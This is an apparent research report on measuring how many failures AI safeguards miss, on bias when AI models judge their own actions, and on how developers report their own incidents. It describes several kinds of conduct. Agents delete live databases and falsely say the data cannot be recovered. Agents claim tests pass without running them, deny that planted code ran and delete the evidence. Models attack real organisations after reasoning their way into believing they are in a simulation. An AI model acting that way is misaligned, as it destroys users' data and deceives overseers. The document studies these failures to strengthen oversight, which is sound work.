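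Chang and Zhang prove that if the detectors tend to find the same failures, the formula still gives a lower bound on the total number of failures, leaving sampling error aside. An author can then write that joint recall is "at most about 70%". For the two readers of the coffee brand's conversations, the formula gives about 17 defects (15 × 9 / 8), so one reader found at most 89% of the defects and the other at most 53%.

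Detectors that specialise in different failures cause the opposite error, an overestimate. Dubey found that an AI judge caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of those in which it absorbed corrupted content, while a statistical monitor caught all of the latter. If there were 50 failures of each kind and the monitor also caught ten of the drift cases, the judge would find 59 failures and the monitor 60, with 19 in common. The formula would then estimate 186 failures, although there are only 100 and the detectors have found them all. Applying the formula to each kind separately would give the correct figure of 50 for each.

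Running one detector several times does not provide the independence the method needs. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's documentation audit, the three Sonnet runs found 22, 23 and 25 of the 47 real errors on the list, and 30 different errors in total. If the runs were independent, the share of errors that all three missed would equal the product of the shares that each missed. The total number of errors that satisfies this condition is just over 30, so an author would wrongly conclude that the three runs had found nearly all the errors.

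Adding the other two models did not solve the problem. If the nine runs had missed errors independently, their recall implies that about 0.5 errors would have been missed by all nine. The actual number was 12. The runs shared a prompt and a set of tools, and related models tend to make the same mistakes. Some of the errors were also hard for anyone to find by reading the current files. Five were visible only in the project's history, and the runs found two of those.

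Detectors that work in different ways, such as a fixed rule and a human reader, are a better pair than two runs of one model. Even then, the result is usually an upper limit on recall, so it can show that a safeguard misses many failures but not that it misses few.

### Bounding the chance of a new type of failure

Before releasing an agent, developers may care less about the share of failures found than about the kinds they have never seen. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next session will produce a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 1,000 sessions produced 12 kinds of failure, five of them only once, the estimated chance is about 0.5%. If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably more that have not appeared yet.

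Developers tend to look at such an estimate repeatedly and stop testing when it is low enough. That makes them likely to stop on a lucky dip. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, provide an upper bound that remains valid however often developers check it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Define a failure, and decide when two failures count as the same type.
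2. Draw tasks at random from those the agent will face in use, and run it on them.
3. Label each session as containing a new type of failure or not, and update the bound.
4. Stop when the bound falls below a threshold chosen in advance.

The calculation tests whether the chance of a new type is still 1% or more by imagining a gambler who starts with £1. In the simplest version, the gambler's money grows by 1% after each session without a new type and shrinks to a hundredth of its value after each session with one. If the chance is 1% or more, the gambler can't expect to gain, and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. Reaching £20 is therefore good evidence that the chance is below 1%.

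Reaching that point takes about 300 consecutive sessions without a new type, in line with the rule of three. One new type sets the gambler back by about 460 sessions. Li and colleagues reduce these losses by averaging over many smaller stakes and later starting points.

They tested the method on SWE-Chat, a collection of about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, whose failures they sorted into 538 types. Bringing the bound below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average when every label was correct. With a cheap AI labeller and random checks against the correct labels, it took 8,943 sessions but only 896 checks. In this experiment, the "correct" labels also came from an AI model. Ten per cent is a lenient threshold, and reaching it took many sessions because there were so many rare types.

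The bound assumes that the test tasks are drawn independently and match real use, or differ from it in a known way. It no longer applies if users later bring other kinds of task. It also depends on the labels. If the labeller always overlooks one type of failure, the bound will be too low. Li and colleagues therefore require every true failure to have some chance of being checked against the correct label, including those the AI labeller misses. In practice, this again means reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases.

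Authors can make the bound look better by defining failure types broadly. If "the agent did something wrong" is a single type, no failure after the first counts as a new type. A useful definition might treat two failures as the same type only if the same fix would prevent both.

The bound also does not account for severity, since a misspelt file name and a deleted database each count as one new type. Even a bound as low as 1% per session allows up to 1,000 sessions with an unfamiliar failure in every 100,000.

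### What to write when recall was not measured

Authors who have no estimate of recall can still say so beside the main result, give a plausible range for it, and show whether the conclusion holds across that range.

In the permission check example, recorded destructive actions fell from 5% of sessions to 2%, a reduction of 60%. If the detectors found between 50% and 90% of destructive actions, and that share may have differed between the two conditions, the true reduction could be anywhere from 28% to 78%. It is smallest if the detectors found 90% with the check off and 50% with it on, which gives true rates of 5.6% and 4%. It is largest if those shares are reversed, which gives true rates of 10% and 2.2%. Under these assumptions the check reduced destructive actions, but not necessarily by 60%.

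The paper could put it like this:

> We did not measure how many destructive actions our detectors missed. If they found between 50% and 90% of these actions in each condition, the check reduced destructive actions by between 28% and 78%. The check would have had no effect if recall with it on was only 40% of recall with it off.

The last sentence matters most to readers who doubt the range, because it lets them judge whether such a large drop in recall is likely. The range needs a justification, such as a small review of unflagged runs or results for a similar detector. It should not be optimistic by default, since the coffee brand's gate caught two of nine recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 defects in another. If recall could be as low as 10%, the evidence would not support the claim that the permission check helped.

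When reviewers have not removed false alarms from the reported rate, the correction has to allow for them. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which Zhang and colleagues apply to AI judges, does this:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Here the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the detector flags. If a judge flags 10% of conversations and has a recall of 20%, the true failure rate is 50% with no false alarms, but 33% if the judge also flags 5% of sound conversations. Authors who know neither the recall nor the false-alarm rate should calculate the true failure rate over a range of values for both.

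Dividing the number of flagged failures by the detector's recall cannot correct for missed failures when the detector flagged nothing, because the result is still zero. Authors then need to review some unflagged cases or state that their data do not put an upper limit on the failure rate.

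## AI systems that analyse their own failures

AI models now produce many of the labels used to estimate recall. In the SWE-Chat experiment, even the labels treated as correct came from an AI model. If the same model or a closely related one also produced the failures, readers need to know how this could have affected the results.

### Five roles in a study

Suppose a coding agent deletes branches it should have left alone, and a researcher includes the case in a study. An AI model could hold any of these roles:

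| Role | What it does in this case |
|---|---|
| Agent | Issues the command that deletes the branches |
| Source | Explains afterwards what happened and why |
| Judge | Decides whether the deletion was a failure, and how serious |
| Labeller | Sorts the failure by type or cause |
| Author | Chooses what to report and writes the paper |

A model that judges its own action may be too lenient. A separate instance of the same model may judge fairly but share the agent's blind spots. A model asked to explain a failure may give a fluent account that does not match what happened. These problems need different remedies. Judging the action in a new session can remove much of the leniency but leaves the blind spots. Checking the logs can reveal a false account but cannot determine how risky an action was.

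### Leniency towards its own actions

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own. The study covered four main settings and ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released in 2024 or 2025.

| Setting | What the models rated |
|---|---|
| Code correctness | Patches (code changes) for real software problems, which the researchers also checked by running tests |
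| Code risk | Patches with a security flaw that a planted comment had induced a model to write |
| Computer use | Actions in 200 situations such as phishing emails and malware pop-ups |
| Confidential email | An assistant's decisions to forward company secrets when threatened with replacement |

Khullar and colleagues presented actions in three ways. In the baseline, the model saw the action in the user's message at the start of a new conversation. In the "same turn" version, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response. In the "previous turn" version, the action appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. They also varied whether the model had really produced the action.

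The code correctness results are the easiest to interpret, because the tests show which patches work. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, its ratings had an AUROC of 0.99, meaning a 99% chance that a randomly chosen working patch was rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn version and 0.89 in the same-turn version, so the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from about 1% in a new conversation to 11% in the same turn. Most of the change came from higher ratings for failing patches.

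In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted malicious instruction. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer used as a safeguard approves 4% of such patches in a new conversation. With the bias, it would approve 20%, and its recall would fall from 96% to 80%.

In the email setting, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of some real document disclosures at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when they appeared as its own actions. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

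The bias was strongest when models rated actions they had just generated. When another model had written a patch, presenting it as the judge's own often made no difference. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 kept an AUROC of 0.99 on GPT-5's patches in every format. That comparison involves two different judges, but ratings across all pairs of models showed the same pattern. Some bias appeared in the computer-use setting, even though the models had not produced the actions.

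Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote. This can overstate how well the monitor will judge its own actions, so authors should measure its recall on actions it has just generated. The size of the effect in real deployments is uncertain because Khullar and colleagues used simple prompts and short conversations, and newer models may behave differently.

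### Blaming the agent or the circumstances

A model's role can also affect the cause it gives for a failure. In psychology, actor–observer asymmetry is people's tendency to blame circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in AI models in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*.

GPT-5.1 wrote 200 records of failures that a reader could reasonably blame on either the agent or its circumstances, such as a timeout that could come from a slow server or from poor settings. Half involved a person and an agent, and half involved a planning agent and an executing agent. Six models then judged each record twice, once as the agent and once as an outside auditor, and had to choose one of the two causes.

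The models changed their answer in 303 of the 1,200 pairs of judgements (25%). In 258 of those 303, they blamed circumstances when cast as the agent and blamed the agent when cast as the auditor. Random changes should go in both directions about equally often, so they cannot explain a split of 258 to 45. The rate of change ranged from 6% for GPT-5.1 on records with a person to 39% for DeepSeek-V3.2 on records with two agents.

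These records had no right answer, so the experiment does not show which role is more accurate. Li and colleagues ran a second test on cases where they knew whether the agent had lacked necessary information or had reasoned badly from sufficient information. Two models were 1 to 8 percentage points more accurate when asked to diagnose a case from both roles instead of one, while a third was slightly less accurate. None of the three got more than 56% right, so adding an opposing reviewer is not a dependable remedy.

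Researchers who study safeguards often use the cause of a failure to decide what to fix. If a labeller blames a tool for failures that the agent caused, developers will repair the tool and the failures will continue.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether telling a model that an action was its own affects its judgment. Khullar and colleagues found that stating this in a new conversation typically moved average ratings by less than half a point out of ten. Li and colleagues changed only the instructions about the model's role, yet many answers changed. The results may differ because Li and colleagues deliberately used ambiguous cases, in which the assigned role can more easily change the answer.

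### Whether to call it a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest normally means that someone stands to gain from a particular conclusion. The term fits a company that grades its own product, but it fits an AI model only loosely. Khullar and colleagues found the bias in models that they consider very unlikely to be scheming, and the pattern does not look like self-protection. A model protecting itself should judge a patch more leniently whenever it knows that it wrote the patch, but telling models that they had written it made little difference. The term can also suggest that telling a model to "be objective" would help, but Li and colleagues report that this typically produces defensive justifications.

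The term "conflict of interest" is arguably still appropriate, because conflict-of-interest rules do not depend on proving a motive. Journals ask authors to declare their funding whether or not it influenced them, because readers cannot tell from the paper whether it did. Readers also cannot tell whether a model was biased when it judged its own work, and the same remedies apply: declaring the overlap of roles and letting someone else make the decision. Authors who use the term can add that they mean this overlap, not that the model wanted a particular result.

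### Errors shared by related models

Even an impartial judge can miss a failure if it has the same blind spot as the agent. Agreement among several AI judges is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. Similarly, repeated documentation audits by related models kept missing the same errors.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The design effect formula used earlier for sessions from one deployment implies that ten such judges carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5). *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study in which nine judges from seven model families supplied only about two independent votes.

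Choosing judges from different providers may not make their errors much less correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, a different kind of AI judge. Possible causes include shared training and an overly literal reading of the instructions, but the data could not separate them.

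Evidence is mixed on whether AI judges favour models from their own family. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), four judges assessed conversations by two agents, one built on Claude and the other on GPT-4o. Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient on the Claude agent's failures and GPT-6 Sol on the GPT-4o agent's, but GPT-5 mini, also from OpenAI, was harsher on the GPT-4o agent. With only two agents, the study cannot separate the effect of model family from that of capability.

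### Accounts that do not match the record

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a code freeze, when the agent was not supposed to change anything, and that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives. The agent acknowledged the deletion, and Replit's chief executive confirmed it. But the agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because every version of the database had been destroyed. Lemkin found that rolling back the database did work, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse*.

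The false part of the agent's account spread to other sources. Hackaday (2025) reported that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost. The OECD's AI-generated incident record, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to permanent data loss. A researcher who rated the severity of incidents from such records would overstate the harm in this case.

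The agent also said that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. Researchers could use a log to confirm that the queries came back empty, but not that panic led to the deletion. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database gave a similar confession, saying it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only the staging environment (Raj, *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*). Such a confession is new text that the model writes in reply to a question, so researchers should treat it as a hypothesis about the cause.

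Researchers with access to logs have documented false reports more systematically. In one session in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), an agent wrote "All tests pass" after reading files and searching the text of the tests, without running any of them. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in projects where a planted file could run instead of a legitimate software module. Thirteen final reports mentioned the security problem, but three denied that the planted code had run, although independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions in those trials. In other trials, an agent deleted or overwrote the file showing that the planted code had run, so inspecting the finished project would also have misled a reviewer.

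It is hard to say how common false reports are. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found. This is a share of detected episodes, so it does not show how many sessions contained a false report. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) looked for agents that took a shortcut and then reported the job as done. Most of the 14 configurations tested never did so in 12 runs, though that result is compatible with a rate of up to 22%.

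Agents may be more reliable when they report failure than when they report success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' reports with the record of their work. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. With a sample this small, the true rate of contradicted admissions could still be as high as about 13% (95% upper bound). Admissions also need checking because they can be partly wrong. The Replit agent correctly reported that it had deleted the database but was wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

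### What self-analysis can contribute

Supporters of self-analysis reply that it requires few resources, starts with the full context and finds real errors. Wu's AI personal assistant provides some support for this. Each day, a language model that Wu calls the observer criticised the previous day's output. It found real faults, including a fabricated report and two bugs in the observer itself. One bug was a wrong file path that the observer had been released with, and the other was a sampling fault that led it to report a text as truncated when it was not.

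Wu concludes that an AI judge needs the same safeguards as the components it judges, including tests of whether it detects deliberate sabotage. Wu reports only that the share of failures found through self-observation is "rising", so the observer's recall is unknown.

Wu says that one person could not have produced 22 detailed postmortems and thousands of tests in eight weeks without an AI collaborator. But the AI also tended to match symptoms quickly to plausible fixes. In one chain of incidents, it took five successive fixes to reach a problem that could be solved by copying a single file. Partly because of this tendency, Wu requires a diagram of the whole causal chain before any fix.

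Researchers can give a new session the full transcript, which weakens the argument about context. This costs more because the model has to process the transcript again. Continuing the original session avoids that expense but also produces the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured.

The best reason to use self-analysis is that it can find real errors, but it supports some claims better than others. Suppose an agent reviews 1,000 of its own runs and reports 40 failures, all of which the logs confirm. At least 40 failures then occurred, no matter who found them. But the claim that the other 960 runs were sound depends on the agent's judgement, which would be too favourable if the agent were lenient. Authors can use self-analysis to find candidate failures, but someone else should review a sample of the unflagged runs.

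### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to judge each action in a new session and hide its source from the judge. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, a new conversation alone restored GPT-5's AUROC to 0.99. The judge may still recognise its own style, and earlier research cited in the paper links such recognition to a preference for the model's own text. Hiding authorship also does not remove blind spots that the judge shares with the model that acted.

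A judge from another model family may catch some errors that the agent's own model misses, although the correlations above suggest the gain can be small. With several judges, the rule for combining their votes can also change the result. The four judges in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* split two against two on 27% of conversations. Counting ties as passes exaggerated the gap between the two agents by 8.3 percentage points in one of the two domains tested, while counting them as failures gave errors of at most 2.7 points. Authors should therefore choose the rule before they see the results.

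Human labels on a sample provide a check that does not depend on another model, but simple agreement can make a poor judge look good. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example with 100 cases. Two graders both pass 85 cases and both fail 5, and each fails another 5 that the other passes. They agree on 90% of cases. Since each passes 90 of the 100, they would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa, which corrects for this, is therefore only 0.44:

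kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Of the 15 cases that at least one grader marked as a failure, the graders agreed on only five. A study of failures should report agreement on failures as well as overall agreement. Kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both correct for chance agreement, but they tend to be low when nearly all cases get the same rating. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports alpha alongside an index that is less sensitive to this, and also measures agreement on the decisions that determine the final result.

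Naik and colleagues also show why a consistent judge may not be correct. They had AI judges assign each of 30 agent projects a level for how well it was engineered. When the judges saw the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 projects kept their level, but when the evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. Authors should therefore report which files or parts of the transcript the judge received, and test whether a different selection changes the verdict.

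Authors can check factual claims by recalculating the numbers from logs. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier advice to tie an agent's status reports to the commands it ran, the changes it made and checks of the system's state. Jarmak proposes a similar rule, under which an agent's own report can mark work as ready for checking but only independent evidence can mark it as complete. The logs need to be out of the agent's reach, and someone should check that the counting program works, especially if the same model wrote it. Recalculation checks the counts but not the judgements, as with the figures in Wu's repository.

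### An example of separated roles

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a customer-service system for a food-delivery platform in seven countries and regions. The platform's own model talks to customers and learns from its mistakes, but it does not decide what counts as a mistake. Jiang and colleagues argue that a model that diagnosed its own failures would reinforce its own errors. They divide the work as follows:

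1. An external AI model screens the conversations. It cannot see which model handled them or how other checks scored them.
2. For suspicious cases, an analysis stage writes a record that links each conclusion to evidence in the conversation.
3. A separate reviewer challenges the record and returns a verdict of failure, expected behaviour or inconclusive. Inconclusive cases stay undecided and never count as examples of good behaviour.
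4. For confirmed failures, another stage determines whether the fault lies with the model, its instructions, a tool, the judge or the infrastructure. Where feasible, it replays the case with one of these changed.
5. Only failures caused by the model lead to further training, and a person approves each new version.

In simulated tests, the system also checks actions against its own records. For example, it counts a refund only if the software carried it out, regardless of what the agent told the customer.

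Over five rounds of training, the rate of confirmed failures on a fixed test of 559 simulated conversations fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, or from about 36 failures to 11. The other measures changed less. The share of test cases that the model completed correctly rose from 93.0% to 94.1%, and user satisfaction rose from 4.6 points below the previous GPT-5.4 agent's to about the same level.

The difference may arise partly because the same inspection procedure identified failures for training and scored the result, so the model may have learned in part to avoid what this procedure flags. An external model runs both the analysis and the review, so the two stages could miss the same failures if they use the same model. Jiang and colleagues describe the confirmed failure rate as a lower bound, because cases that were inconclusive or never received a full review do not count as failures. Separating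 the roles protects against self-judgement, but estimating recall would still require human labels on a random sample.

### What to disclose about AI involvement

A statement that "AI tools assisted with this research" does not tell readers which results could be biased. Jarmak's book offers a better model, in a table that marks each step of the work as automated, assisted or human. In an assisted step, a system makes a proposal and a person decides. Authors of a safeguard study could report the following:

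| What to disclose | Useful detail |
|---|---|
| Models and roles | The exact version used in each role, and whether any of them share a family or a session with the agent |
| Information given | The prompts, the parts of the record each model saw, and whether it knew who had produced the action |
| Human decisions | Which steps were automated, assisted or human, and how often people overruled the model |
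| Checks on judgements | How many cases people labelled without seeing the model's answer, how they chose those cases, and how well the labels agreed |
| Checks on numbers | Which figures someone recalculated from logs, and who wrote the program that did it |
| Undecided cases | How many there were, and how the analysis treated them |

The disclosure should also say how the overlap of roles may have affected the main result. With invented figures, it could read:

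> The agent ran on Claude Opus 5.5. A new session of the same model sorted the agent's 60 failures by cause, without access to the agent's explanations, and attributed 24 of them (40%) to a tool. Two people then worked together to sort a random 30 of the failures, without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 24 of the 30 (kappa 0.56). The model attributed 12 of the 30 to a tool and the people attributed 8, so our figure of 40% is probably too high. We recalculated all other counts from server logs that the agent could not edit.

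## Developers and operators who report on their own safeguards

The people who build or run a safeguard know it best, but a poor result may hurt their sales or reputation, or delay a release. Readers usually can't tell whether these interests affected a study. Researchers can test an AI judge for leniency by showing it the same action with and without the suggestion that the action was its own, but they have no such test for a company. Readers are therefore helped by knowing which decisions these interests could have affected.

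### Where an interest can enter

Suppose a company that sells a coding agent studies the agent's permission check. The company decides whether a blocked deletion attempt counts as a failure. It also decides whether to review a random sample of sessions or only those that customers complained about, and whether the engineers who wrote the check will label them. If the agent deletes a folder, the engineers might blame the model, the check, the customer's settings or a supplier. Finally, the company decides whether to publish the study.

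An honest team could defend the favourable option each time, but the effects add up. If reviewers found 60 incidents and the company left out 15 blocked attempts, 10 incidents it attributed to customers' settings and 5 it attributed to a supplier, it would report 30.

Decisions not to publish are the hardest for readers to detect. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the incident until then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

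### Two studies by insiders

Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak (2026), in *Agent Mesh*, studied 147 incidents on a platform where AI agents write, test and repair software. The team that built the platform also diagnosed the incidents, and Shaikh and colleagues call this lack of independence the study's principal limitation. They add that insiders have the advantage of holding the full records and can undo a fix to see whether the failure returns. They ran this test for every diagnosis they describe as confirmed.

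They also kept a record of diagnoses that turned out to be wrong. In one case, they blamed a component for publishing the same event twice, but measurements showed it was working correctly. In another, they suspected the system lacked a retry mechanism, but the mechanism had operated twice in the run they were examining. They argue that readers should not trust a collection of incidents in which nobody ever withdrew a diagnosis.

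Undoing a fix tests the stated cause of a recorded failure, but not whether the team recorded the right failures or whether outsiders would have sorted them the same way. Shaikh and colleagues therefore give no breakdown of the 147 incidents by type, which they say "would measure our labelling more than the system".

Shaikh and colleagues are less careful elsewhere. They call loops of individually successful actions the "dominant failure mode" of the agents, and the blocking of correct work the "characteristic failure" of an enforcement layer (the part of the platform that checks and restricts agents' actions). Both claims are about frequency, and they say the record can't support claims of that kind. A wrongly blocked agent tends to keep trying until it exhausts its budget or someone notices, while a forbidden action that gets through may look like ordinary work, so the team was more likely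 to record wrongful blocks than missed violations. Both claims also support the design they recommend.

The individual cases are stronger evidence. In one, an agent spent 107 turns without getting a change accepted because a restriction kept it from reading the file that contained the fault. Twelve such incidents are enough to show that wrongful blocks happen and can seriously disrupt an agent's work.

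Alzahrani (2026), in *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research*, discloses even more overlap between roles. The physician and researcher studied a personal AI research environment for 115 days while being "simultaneously user, system designer, data source, analyst, and beneficiary". Alzahrani also discloses an association with Aqrab.ai, a research-methods project whose files were in the workspace.

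Alzahrani used keywords and rules to find 889 events related to failures and safety, or about nine per active day. The total combines failures with verifications, corrections and safety rules, so a rise could mean that the agents failed more often or that someone checked them more carefully. Alzahrani says the events need independent validation before anyone treats them as definitive rates.

Despite this thorough disclosure, Alzahrani concludes that the system "expanded the capacity and scope of academic work". The study had no baseline period and no systematic count of abandoned or failed work, so it can't support that conclusion.

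### How Anthropic's explanation of its incidents changed

Anthropic's explanation of why Claude models attacked real organisations during its cybersecurity tests changed over six weeks in 2026.

On 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they were offline, so it thought they could arguably be reasonable in believing that everything they found was simulated. It was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped once it realised its target was real.

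The same post contained evidence against this interpretation. Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" if it was on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. Anthropic said that the lengths the model went to to publish the package fell short of ideal behaviour.

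On 10 August, US Representative Greg Casar led dozens of colleagues in asking Anthropic and OpenAI for logs and further information, according to his *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Anthropic replied on 24 August without releasing the logs. A week later, it publicly attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

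On 2 September, Casar (2026) called Anthropic's reply insufficient. The company had assured him that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the behaviour. He objected that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim without the logs, and that Anthropic had mentioned follow-up experiments but said very little about their results.

On 9 September, Anthropic revised its July interpretation and called the behaviour misaligned. It identified recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. Anthropic wrote of its earlier post that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

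Much of the new evidence came from experiments in which Anthropic's researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and edited the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the environment was real made little difference to what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model whose decision to stop had seemed encouraging in July continued its attack in most reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

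Anthropic also tested its claim about safeguards and found that the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents disclosed in July, while the auto mode classifier would have blocked two. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, but in July it withheld the others to protect the affected organisations.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate quoted in the newsletter thezvi, separately criticized Anthropic's letter to Congress for calling the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Calvin says that Anthropic later walked this back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better but defended its overall record. The letter's wording is consistent with Anthropic's September finding that the models pursued no goals beyond their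 assigned task, but the quoted sentence omits the biased reasoning and the recklessness.

It is hard to tell how far Anthropic's interests shaped its first explanation. For a company that sells AI models, a configuration error in a partner's test environment is less damaging than a flaw in the models. Anthropic says it did only a preliminary analysis because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which is also plausible. It published the correction itself, before any outside investigators had reported. Developers can avoid the problem in a first report by separating what they observed from how they explain it, for example by writing, "The models wrote that they were in a simulation. We have not tested whether they believed it."

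In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, Raftari (2026) ranks evidence about the 2026 incidents in three levels, with first-hand accounts, including those by the companies involved, at the top, followed by attributed news reports and then unverified summaries. A company's report may be the best source for what its models did but a weak source for why they did it. Raftari acknowledges that participants wrote much of the public record and does not claim forensic independence.

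In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR concluded that another of Anthropic's self-assessments, its August risk report, had understated how fast AI research at the company was accelerating. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. According to thezvi, METR still considered the risk low, so its review corrected an important input to the report without changing its main conclusion.

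### Disclosure, second labelling and outside audits

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and the weakest. It helps readers decide which results to examine closely, but it does not correct those results, as Alzahrani's study shows.

In blind second labelling, someone outside the team classifies the cases from the original records without seeing the team's answers. The developer who reviewed Nous's alerts, by contrast, knew what Nous had decided. The Agent Mesh team stored a full record of each of the 81 runs it had identified, so it could use blind second labelling by removing the diagnoses and giving a random sample of the records to an outside engineer.

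The direction of disagreement between labellers matters more than their overall rate of agreement. Suppose a team blames its safeguard for 6 of 40 failures, and a second labeller blames it for the same 6 and another 6. They agree on 34 of the 40 cases, or 85%, but the second labeller blames the safeguard for twice as many failures. A second labeller from the same company may share the team's interest in a favourable result, and even an impartial one sees only the failures that the team recorded.

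An outside auditor can also look for omitted failures if they get the complete list of cases and draw the sample themselves. If the auditor checks 60 randomly chosen cases that the company classed as sound and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate among such cases is about 5%. The result gives no such bound if the company picks the cases.

Raftari argues that an audit is only as credible as its coverage. In his September letter, Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation its search covered, or whether it could now affirm that there had been only three incidents. A week later, Anthropic announced a fourth incident, found in transcripts that the search had missed. A company can make such gaps easier to find by stating which records exist, which ones it searched and why it excluded the rest.

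### What an external investigator needs

An external investigation goes further because investigators can test the company's explanation. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies log serious incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least review in depth, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR considers necessary.

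| Access | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Complete transcripts or test environments | Whether the company's account matches what the models did |
| The ability to run the models involved | How often the behaviour recurs, and what makes it more or less likely |
| Interviews with staff | Who noticed warning signs, and what they did about them |
| The ability to search training data with AI classifiers | How often similar behaviour occurred during training |

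METR also suggests retraining models without parts of the training data to see whether those parts contributed to the behaviour. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but says a narrower initial one could establish the basic facts sooner.

Anthropic's change of interpretation shows why it is important to be able to run the models. Its July account relied largely on what the models had written. Its researchers reran one model and learned that its decision to stop was unusual, which an investigator with only the transcripts could not have discovered.

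Under the agreement Anthropic announced in September, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. A week before the announcement, Casar had asked whether Anthropic would commit to publishing METR's findings in full, and by what date.

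### Grading an auditor's independence

The word "independent" can describe very different audit arrangements. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit from 0 to 3 on three questions.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What technology does the auditor share with the audited system? | How hard is the evidence to falsify? |
|---|---|---|---|
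| 0 | The agent or its operators, who review themselves | The same model version, tools and hosting | It is the agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different model version, with shared tools, guardrails or hosting | The agent can't alter it, but the provider can |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | Anyone who alters it later leaves detectable traces |
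| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, which pays the auditor and can enforce access | No AI component, and a separate route to the data | Even the provider can't fabricate it undetected |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a single weakness can produce an undeserved favourable result. METR's investigation of Anthropic would get at most 2 for control, since Anthropic chose METR and grants its access. It would probably get 1 for evidence if it relies on transcripts that Anthropic stores and could alter. Its overall grade would then be at most 1, however careful the investigators are.

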